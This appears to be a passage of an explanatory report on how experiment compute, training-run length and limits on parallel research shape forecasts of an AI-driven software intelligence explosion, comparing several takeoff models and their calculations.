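In the last row, the runs overlap. Each still takes 60 days, but the laboratory starts a new one every 20 days. The run that starts on day 60 can use the result of the first run but not those of the two still in progress. If half of all runs had to wait for the run just before them to finish, the average gap between starts would be 40 days and the speedup would be 2.5. Overlapping saves time but needs enough chips for three runs at once.

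A laboratory with many spare chips could start the next experiment for every possible result of the current one without waiting for it to finish. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, three dependent steps take seven runs (1 + 2 + 4) and finish in the time of one. Ten steps would take 1,023 runs. Predicting the outcomes reduces the number of runs. A researcher who predicts each outcome correctly 80 percent of the time could launch a single chain of three runs at once, and on average 2.4 of them would be the ones needed given the earlier results.

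Amdahl's law is the CES function from the economic models with ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) and γ equal to the share of the cycle spent waiting, which makes it a fairly pessimistic choice. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how far AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law represents the first two as f and S and in effect fixes the third. Duraisamy himself calls the calculation simplistic.

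People can also be the slow step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI agents, treating human judgment as the part that can't be split up. If people must make a tenth of the decisions, no number of agents can make the work more than ten times faster. In the 100-day cycle, a two-day human review hardly matters today, but once thinking is instant and runs take six days, it lowers the speedup from 16.7 to 12.5 times. The model is deliberately simplified, and Liang thinks it is most likely to fail for agents that learn during a task.

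### How long frontier training runs last

The longest single wait in AI research is the training run of a new frontier model. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (July 2025), Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Their training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

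They expect this to stop because a very long run locks in old technology. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, had argued that a run of more than 14 to 15 months would lose to one that started later with better chips and algorithms. The reasoning fits in one formula. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and has to use the technology available when the run starts. If efficiency grows at a rate g, a run of length T delivers effective compute in proportion to

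T · e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Emberson and Edelman estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same price. Together these make g about 1.4 a year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches their median (their interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months). Their trend in run length reaches that limit around May 2027, though the interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

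The medians imply that a typical frontier run lasted about 4.6 months in July 2025 and, if the trend continued, about seven months by October 2026. Little public data exists to check this. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on the 2025 analysis and said only that runs can take three months or more.

Under this formula, the best run is always 1.44 times as long as efficiency takes to double. If automated researchers doubled efficiency every month on fixed hardware, the best run would last about 44 days. Developers have let runs grow longer while progress was slow enough to make that worthwhile, so the trend is not evidence of how short a run could be.

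### Why adding chips stops helping

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how to change the model's weights, and change them. The next step starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until the previous step ends. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this serial depth. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens the time each run's sequence of steps takes.

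Adding chips does speed up a training run for a while, because they can divide up the arithmetic within each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has 100,000 steps of 80 seconds each, with 70 seconds spent on arithmetic and 10 on exchanging results between chips. The run takes 93 days. With ten times the chips, the arithmetic takes 7 seconds per step and the run takes 20 days, which is only 4.7 times as fast. Even with unlimited chips, the exchanges alone would take 12 days. In practice, the exchange usually gets slower as the number of chips grows. A developer could instead use the extra chips to process more data in each step and take fewer steps, but beyond some batch size the extra data barely improve each update.

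Reinforcement learning adds another sequence of steps that must happen in order, because a model writes its attempts one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a 32,000-token answer takes more than five minutes, so 2,000 training rounds that each wait for one such answer take over a week, however many chips are used. Laboratories can start the next round before the slowest answers arrive, but they then train on attempts from a slightly outdated model.

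### Ways around the long run

A laboratory can use better algorithms to shorten its training runs instead of making its models more capable. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that after full automation AI software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The laboratory must also halve the time it takes to train each new model, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles every six doublings of software instead of every five. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the laboratory needs two, so retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios.

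The argument assumes that a run with half the compute takes half the time. That holds for an improvement that cuts the number of steps, such as a better rule for updating the weights. An improvement that cuts the arithmetic within each step saves less time once the chips spend most of their time exchanging results.

Contributors to the NanoGPT speed record halved the training time about every 4.4 months on the same eight chips. Training a small model on eight chips, however, involves few of the communication delays of a frontier run.

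Forethought also simulated research in which efficiency initially doubles roughly every month, about ten times faster than at the time of writing. The table gives the number of months until software improvement becomes infinite in the model, which marks the point where the model must break down.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Runs start at 30 days | Runs start at 100 days |
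|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long in the simulation, compared with 20 percent longer in the calculation with five and six doublings. Forethought attributes the difference to the starting point. In the simulation, automation arrives suddenly while training runs are still long, whereas in the calculation, runs shrink gradually as research speeds up. Part of the delay in the simulation is probably due to having less compute for research, because the version without retraining gives all the compute to research and the version with retraining gives it only half.

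Developers could also avoid the wait by keeping one base model and improving it repeatedly through post-training, which can be much quicker than pretraining. The longest run that Khatri and colleagues reported used 100,000 chip-hours, or about four days on 1,000 chips. Automated researchers can benefit almost immediately from better prompts, better tools and more efficient inference, but Forethought's simulations with retraining leave out these improvements. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far post-training or more efficient training can go. Ord is more skeptical of the shortest loops, in which an agent keeps rewriting the software around itself. The agent may improve in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model changes too.

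A laboratory can start a new training run before the last one ends. If each run takes 100 days and a new one starts every 25 days, the laboratory gets a new model every 25 days. Four runs then share the chips, so each must be smaller or slower than a run that uses them all. Overlapping runs put new methods into use sooner, but they do not shorten the loop through which better AI builds better AI, because a model that finishes on day 100 can only help to design runs that start after that.

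### How much parallel researchers add

Waiting for runs is one reason a thousand researchers do not make a thousand times the progress of one. The parallelization exponent λ accounts for the other reasons, mainly duplicated work and dependence on intermediate results that do not exist yet.

If researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, 10 researchers test 9.6 different ideas on average, 100 test 63, and 1,000 test almost all of them. Going from 10 to 100 researchers raises the number of ideas tested 6.6-fold (a λ of 0.82), while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it only 1.6-fold (a λ of 0.2). A shared list of who is testing what would prevent duplication among up to 100 researchers. Any researchers beyond that would have nothing new to test until the first results suggested more ideas.

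Estimates of λ differ widely, and most are judgments:

- Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a median of 0.6, which is an assumption of its model.
- Greenblatt, in his comparison of imaginary companies, guessed 0.7 for a cut in staff and 0.3 for a large increase.
- Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research.

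A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which can't be right as a measure of how well they work in parallel. The estimate is probably too high because compute grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress came from the added compute. Ho and Whitfill also counted published authors, a rough measure of research labor.

The choice of λ matters even when the returns to research effort, r, stay the same. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, with no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, their calculation gives about 37 months.

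### Faster thinking

AI researchers can also think faster, which avoids the penalty for parallel work. One researcher who thinks 30 times as fast does not duplicate her own work, and she has each intermediate conclusion before she needs it. In Forethought's model, with σ set at 1 and labor's weight at 0.5, replacing each researcher with 30 copies speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Making each researcher think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Doing both speeds it up by a factor of 15.

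In the 100-day cycle, however, the same 30-fold speedup in thinking cuts the 40 days of thinking to 1.3 but leaves the 60 days of waiting unchanged, so the whole cycle becomes 1.63 times as fast. The two results differ because Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same runs, while Forethought's function assumes that extra labor can always replace some compute. For the cycle to become 5.5 times as fast, the waiting would have to fall from 60 days to about 17, so researchers would have to learn the same things from runs that take less than a third of the time.

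To a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast as a human, a 60-day run would feel almost five years long. She could spend that time analyzing old results, planning for every outcome and working on questions with shorter tests. But she cannot speed up the steps inside the run, and more thought should become less valuable the longer she goes without new data.

### A limit on how much research fits into a day

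The research equation has no limit of this kind. Even with a λ of 0.3, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, since each doubling of effort raises the pace by 23 percent. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

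He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model. It covers whatever allows people or AI systems to divide up research, do the parts at the same time and put the results together again, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. Useful research effort equals whichever is smaller, the effort available or the effort that this technology can absorb. Both can grow, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

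1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the usual conclusions hold.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

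In the research equation, suppose labor grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, and the limit on useful effort grows in proportion to A^φ, leaving experiment compute aside. With the illustrative values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and the usual model predicts an explosion. Once labor reaches the limit, progress accelerates only if λφ exceeds β, so φ must be above two-thirds. For progress to accelerate, the laboratory must therefore be able to use more than 100 times as much research effort at once each time algorithms become 1,000 times as efficient.

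Past data on r can therefore rule out an explosion on fixed inputs but cannot show that one would occur. Trammell notes that if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, such an explosion is impossible in his model, as it is in the standard one. If algorithms have improved faster, forecasters still need to know how quickly the limit rises. He thinks the historical record provides little evidence about the limit, which seldom mattered in the past because research inputs grew slowly.

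Coordination should improve a great deal when AI systems take over research, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs instantly. Trammell expects a large one-time jump from this, but he also points out that copies share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Wen and colleagues saw a small example of this when their nine unguided agents converged on the same few ideas. Developers may be able to make the copies more varied.

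The serial depth of experiments looks harder to change on a fixed stock of chips. Better methods can reduce the number of steps a run needs, as they did for NanoGPT, but the other remedy, faster chips, requires new hardware.

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the limits on parallel work, and he does not claim that these limits will stop or even delay an explosion. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the effect of working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the test as coordination software improves would show how quickly these limits change.

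### How the length of a round shapes growth

When r is above 1 and nothing else limits progress, the research equation predicts that A becomes infinite on a particular date, though nobody expects that to happen. The prediction depends on improvements feeding back into research instantly. Ord instead models improvement in separate rounds. Each round takes some time, which he calls the generation time, and the better AI starts work on the next round only when the current one ends.

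He then proves that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up without limit. In an example he takes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, each round takes half as long as the one before, so rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. If the nth round instead takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit, so growth cannot become infinite by any finite date, however much A rises in each round.

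Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero, since each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. Suppose each round doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. With no minimum, A becomes infinite after 24 months. With a minimum of one month, the first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round takes one month. Growth then becomes exponential, with A rising 4,096-fold a year, compared with doubling in the first year.

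Even with a minimum round length, growth can be faster than exponential, because the gain per round can rise. If A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it, five rounds of equal length take A to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.26 million. With a fixed number of chips, the gain could also shrink, since a run a third as long uses a third of the compute. Ord does not estimate the minimum time or the gain per round for real laboratories.

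If each round raises A by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to start at the human-driven exponential rate, accelerate as automation shortens the rounds, continue at a faster exponential rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and level off as software nears its limits. An observer in the accelerating phase could not tell from a few months of data whether the acceleration would last. Ord shows that growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after never reaches an infinite value if the pattern continues, even though it would look explosive.

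He therefore suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report how long the rounds take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much AI research is held back by time-intensive steps, and they also want governments to consider requiring reports on how much training runs and experiments slow the research down.

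## How do models of AI takeoff treat the limit, and what do they conclude?

A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI would improve once AI systems do most or all of the research. Most of these models use the research equation or a similar one, but they treat experiment compute differently. Some modelers hold it fixed, some let it grow with the economy, and some leave it out. Nobody has a firm estimate of how well labor can replace compute, so this choice strongly affects how fast a takeoff they forecast.

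### From growing chips to fixed chips

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework was one of the first formal models of takeoff. It covers every input to AI progress, including research on better chips and rising spending on compute, as well as the years in which AI does only part of the work. In such a model, a chip shortage eases as companies buy more chips. Later modelers held compute constant to find out whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

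Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, uses a toy example to show when progress speeds up or fades. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If they take 3 papers and then 4.5, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

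The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. In the example, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The example assumes that writing papers takes no chips beyond those that run the researchers. Eth and Davidson treat the shortage of compute for experiments as a separate obstacle, and think experiments that use less compute could plausibly overcome it.

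### Where the values of r come from

Most estimates of r compare the growth of a field's efficiency with the growth of its research staff. Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which Forethought considers the best available, is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

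Chan and colleagues take their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill. The 90 percent intervals for these estimates are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one of the three excludes a slowdown.

Growing compute probably biases these estimates upward, but Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the true value could be higher. Most estimates leave out post-training improvements and count a more capable system as if it were several weaker ones.

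Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to correct for some of this in Forethought's August 2025 simulation. They started from the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also yields more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
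| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Fixed compute accounts for two of the steps, which together cut r by more than half. Without them, the final value would be about 2.8. The step from 4 to 3 is a judgment, but some data support the step from 3 to 1.7. OpenAI found that efficiency in image recognition, measured at a fixed level of performance, doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's broader measure doubled every 9 months.

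The final 1.2 is not comparable with the 1.2 at the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range. Davidson and Houlden's figure is for labor alone with compute held constant, so it already includes labor's weight of 0.5 in research. Their median parameters, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, give a λ/β of 2.4, which they multiply by 0.5 to get 1.2.

### Three years of progress in one

The simulation starts when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant, set σ at 1 and draw four uncertain parameters at random:

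- The initial speedup of software progress runs from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- Labor's returns run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The pace of progress rises by 0.15 to 0.6 percent when parallel labor rises 1 percent, with a median of 0.3.
- Software can still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits, and returns fall steadily to zero along the way.

Davidson and Houlden base their range for the limits on a comparison with people. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10²⁸ operations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. They then guess how far a learning system could exceed the human brain's efficiency, which they call a massive remaining uncertainty.

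They report the results as years of AI progress at the recent pace. Half of that progress came from software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. In 57 percent of their simulations, at least three years of progress fit into one year or less, and in 18 percent, at least ten years did. These figures hardly changed when they made the company retrain its models from scratch. When they simulated the gradual approach to full automation, with higher returns and more room to improve, the share of simulations with at least three years of progress rose to 59 percent, and the share with at least ten years rose to 32 percent.

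The assumed initial speedup explains most of these one-year figures. If the pace jumped once and then stayed constant, fitting three years of progress into one year would take at least a sixfold jump, which has a 60 percent chance under the assumed range. Fitting in ten years would take at least a 20-fold jump, which has a 17 percent chance. Over a year, simulations that accelerate and those that slow down roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters more over four months. Three years of progress fit into that window in 41 percent of simulations, about twice as often as they would at a constant pace.

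Compute limits therefore affect the headline result mostly through the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden based the range for that speedup on surveys, thought experiments and the Cobb–Douglas calculation that gives a 15-fold speedup. The table below uses a CES function with γ = 0.5 instead of the Cobb–Douglas function and runs the model forward for a year with their median λ and β. This illustration ignores the limits of software.

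| ρ (σ) | Initial speedup of software | Years of overall progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) | 15 | 7.6 or more |
| −0.2 (0.83) | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| −0.4 (0.71) | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| −1 (0.5) | 2.0 | 0.6 |

With ρ = −0.2, the company starts fast enough to make more than three years of progress in a year, but by then labor's returns are only 0.6 and the pace drops steadily. All four rows fit the recent past equally well because labor and compute start out equally important in each. New chips would increase progress in every row. Still, moving ρ from 0 to −0.2, the full range Davidson considers plausible, is enough to change the result from a probable explosion to a year of fast but slowing progress.

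### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with research supplements that estimate in more detail how much automation would speed up research. Forethought summarizes two of these estimates. In one, the forecasters listed ways in which abundant labor could save compute, such as smaller experiments and better priorities. They concluded that AI systems equal to the best human coders would make research 5 times as fast, and systems equal to the best human researchers 417 times as fast. If γ is 0.5, a speedup of 5 is possible when ρ is above about −0.43, while a speedup of 417 requires ρ above about −0.11.

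In the other, AI researchers told the forecasters that they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. Combined with further assumptions, this answer implied a 21-fold speedup from the same 900-fold increase in labor. The answer also suggests that γ is well below 0.5, since with equal weights and σ = 1 a tenfold cut in compute would slow research by 68 percent.

A lower γ greatly raises the maximum speedup. With ρ = −0.4, the researchers' survey answer fits a γ of about 0.15, and unlimited labor could then speed up research about 115-fold, compared with 5.7-fold for a γ of 0.5. These figures assume that the pace of research rises in proportion to research effort (λ = 1). If λ is 0.6, the same answer fits a γ of 0.27 and a maximum speedup of only about 7-fold. Until someone measures λ too, the survey answer is compatible with very different maximum speedups.

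In the project's current model, AI speeds up coding first, and experiment compute then becomes the binding constraint. That model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an alternative with 8, partly because complex models are harder to understand and easier to overfit. Changing one parameter of the larger model, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Because that parameter describes how AI agents' abilities grow, forecasts of when takeoff starts can be very uncertain for reasons largely unrelated to compute, which matters most for how fast takeoff proceeds afterward.

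### Tenfold in 17 months

In their supplement, Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation that leaves out bottlenecks from compute and data. They use the research equation with labor as the only input and, after full automation, set labor proportional to A. This holds if better software lets the same chips run proportionally more researchers. It also holds if better software makes the researchers more capable and that gain counts as a proportional gain in labor, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

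They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The rest follows in four steps:

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
2. A tenfold growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency.
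4. The nine doublings take 4.5 · (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The model's infinitely many remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate speedup that would come if automation multiplied the supply of labor. An initial eightfold speedup, the median in the Forethought simulation, would cut 17 months to about two.

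Adding fixed experiment compute has a much larger effect in the other direction. The following illustration replaces labor alone with a CES function of fixed compute and growing labor. It keeps Chan and colleagues' other assumptions, including the 4.5 months and the absence of an initial jump.

| ρ (σ) | Compute's weight γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2) | Tenfold pace after 20 months | Tenfold pace after 53 months |
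| 0 (1) | Tenfold pace after 26 months | Slows from the start |
| −0.2 (0.83) | Peaks at 2.4 times the starting pace after about 25 months | Slows from the start |
| −0.4 (0.71) | Peaks at about 1.5 times after about 16 months | Slows from the start |

If compute has only a small weight, the forecast is much the same for a ρ of 0.5 or 0, but at −0.2 the tenfold acceleration never happens. The paths for 0 and −0.2 would be hard to tell apart for the first two years or so. After nine doublings, the pace would have risen about fivefold with ρ = 0 and about 2.4-fold with ρ = −0.2.

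If compute has half the weight, progress slows even when σ is 1. Chan and colleagues' r is 1.40/1.01, or 1.39, and multiplying it by labor's weight of one half gives 0.69, below the 1 needed to keep progress from slowing. After nine doublings of A, the growth rate would be a seventh of its starting value with ρ = 0 (σ = 1) and a twenty-fifth with ρ = −0.2. The fall is so steep because β is 1.01, so each doubling of A about halves the growth rate if effort is constant.

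These numbers probably exaggerate the slowdown, because re-estimating λ and β with compute as a separate input would give different values. The illustration also assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments. If they reduced it at the same rate as the compute needed to run AI researchers, the result would again be 17 months for every ρ.

### Fifteen percent per index point

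Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They ask whether a given improvement in AI currently raises research effort by enough to pay for the next improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to R&D) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The first factor is r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because they assume algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year.

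The third factor comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or about 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the index in the same way as more compute.

The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Gaining one index point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. When r is 1, the growth rate holds steady only if research effort rises as fast as efficiency, so the extra point has to bring 15 percent more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would be in a self-sustaining acceleration if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

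Cunningham and colleagues estimate the size of the response by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. The index rose 16 points between the two models. They assume that AI added nothing to engineers' productivity at the start, and they use a fourfold uplift at the end, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers. This works out to a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded.

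Engineers reported the fourfold figure themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite match the 16 points. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

Experiment compute matters here because research depends on it as well as on engineers' work. If labor accounts for half of research effort, making engineers four times as productive only doubles that effort, a rise of 4.4 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point would have taken roughly a twelvefold rise in research effort over the 16 points. And if labor and compute are complements, research effort will respond less to additional labor as labor becomes abundant.

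Other changes would push the result the opposite way. An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If research effort had doubled over the last four points alone, the response over those points would be 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response has been rising.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. With their highest figure, a tenfold gain each year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold 7 percent, below the 9 percent they estimate. So the finding that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration depends on a yearly growth rate that outsiders know to within a factor of about three and only the laboratories can determine more precisely.

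In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

### What changes when money can buy more chips

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model linked research sectors. When they include both software and hardware, they find that automating research in both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks stay hard to automate. This result is a mathematical condition, and nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

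Cunningham and colleagues apply the framework to AI companies. More capable AI brings in revenue or investment, which buys chips for the training and experiments that make AI more capable. Acceleration requires the strengths of the feedback loops to add up to more than 1, so it can happen even if the software loop is weak.

A rough calculation shows how much this could add. The 9 percent response brings the software loop to about 0.59. If an extra index point raises a company's compute budget by y, the added loops contribute 6.5y for training and, assuming compute is two-thirds of research spending, two-thirds of that for research. The total passes 1 when y is about 4 percent. Passing 1 would mean acceleration, but the calculation doesn't show how quickly it would come.

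This loop can go only as fast as chip factories, data centers and power plants can be built, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the software loop. They add that local opposition and regulation could hold it back, and that continued growth in compute might eventually need too large a share of the economy. A shortage of experiment compute could therefore spread a takeoff over years without preventing it.

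The table shows how the main models treat experiment compute. The last two rows are the extremes, a forecast in which compute is the only research input and a model in which experiments need no compute.

| Model | Experiment compute | How labor replaces it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | Fixed; a separate obstacle | Not modeled | r probably above 1 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Fixed | σ = 1, weight 0.5 | 57% chance of three years' progress in one |
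| AI Futures Project, current model | Binds once coding is fast | Partly | Date of automated coder moves from 2028 to 2049 with one parameter |
| Chan and colleagues | Left out | No limit | Tenfold pace in about 17 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of research effort | Measured by response to AI | 9% per index point, 15% needed |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026 | Can grow with the economy | General condition | Explosion possible despite hard tasks |
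| Whitfill and colleagues | The only research input | Not at all | Time horizons slow in step with compute |
| Tadepalli | Left out | No limit | Both conditions met in 49% of draws |

### Does a ceiling settle the question?

One objection to using CES at all is that it is static, so its ceiling describes only the initial speedup, while an explosion depends on what happens as ideas accumulate. Even if a laboratory with a thousand times the labor could go only five times as fast this month, its discoveries might make every chip and researcher more productive next month.

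The objection is right that a ceiling alone cannot decide the matter, since the ceiling rises if discoveries raise the useful output of the compute. But a dynamic model can include the static function. Whitfill and Wu include a CES function in their research equation, so their conditions for an explosion already allow for accumulating ideas.

The objection usually comes with a model in which ideas multiply both inputs and the inputs combine as powers, so adding research effort can raise output without limit. Combining the inputs as powers amounts to setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, at 1. Having ideas multiply both inputs assumes that every improvement in algorithms also makes the compute used for experiments more productive, which is the point in dispute.

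Suppose a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, lets a fixed stock of chips do δ percent more useful experiments. If labor and compute are complements and labor is abundant, effort grows in proportion to A^δ, so progress accelerates only if λδ is greater than β, which means δ must exceed 1/r. For the central estimates of r, δ would have to exceed about 0.83 if r is 1.2, or 0.53 if r is 1.9.

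If δ is 0, the ceiling is permanent and the static picture is correct. If δ is 1, the ceiling rises as fast as software improves, and σ no longer matters. The rough check against Barnett's catalog corresponds to a δ of only about 0.2 to 0.25. None of the models in the table includes an estimate of δ for a laboratory that is trying to raise it.
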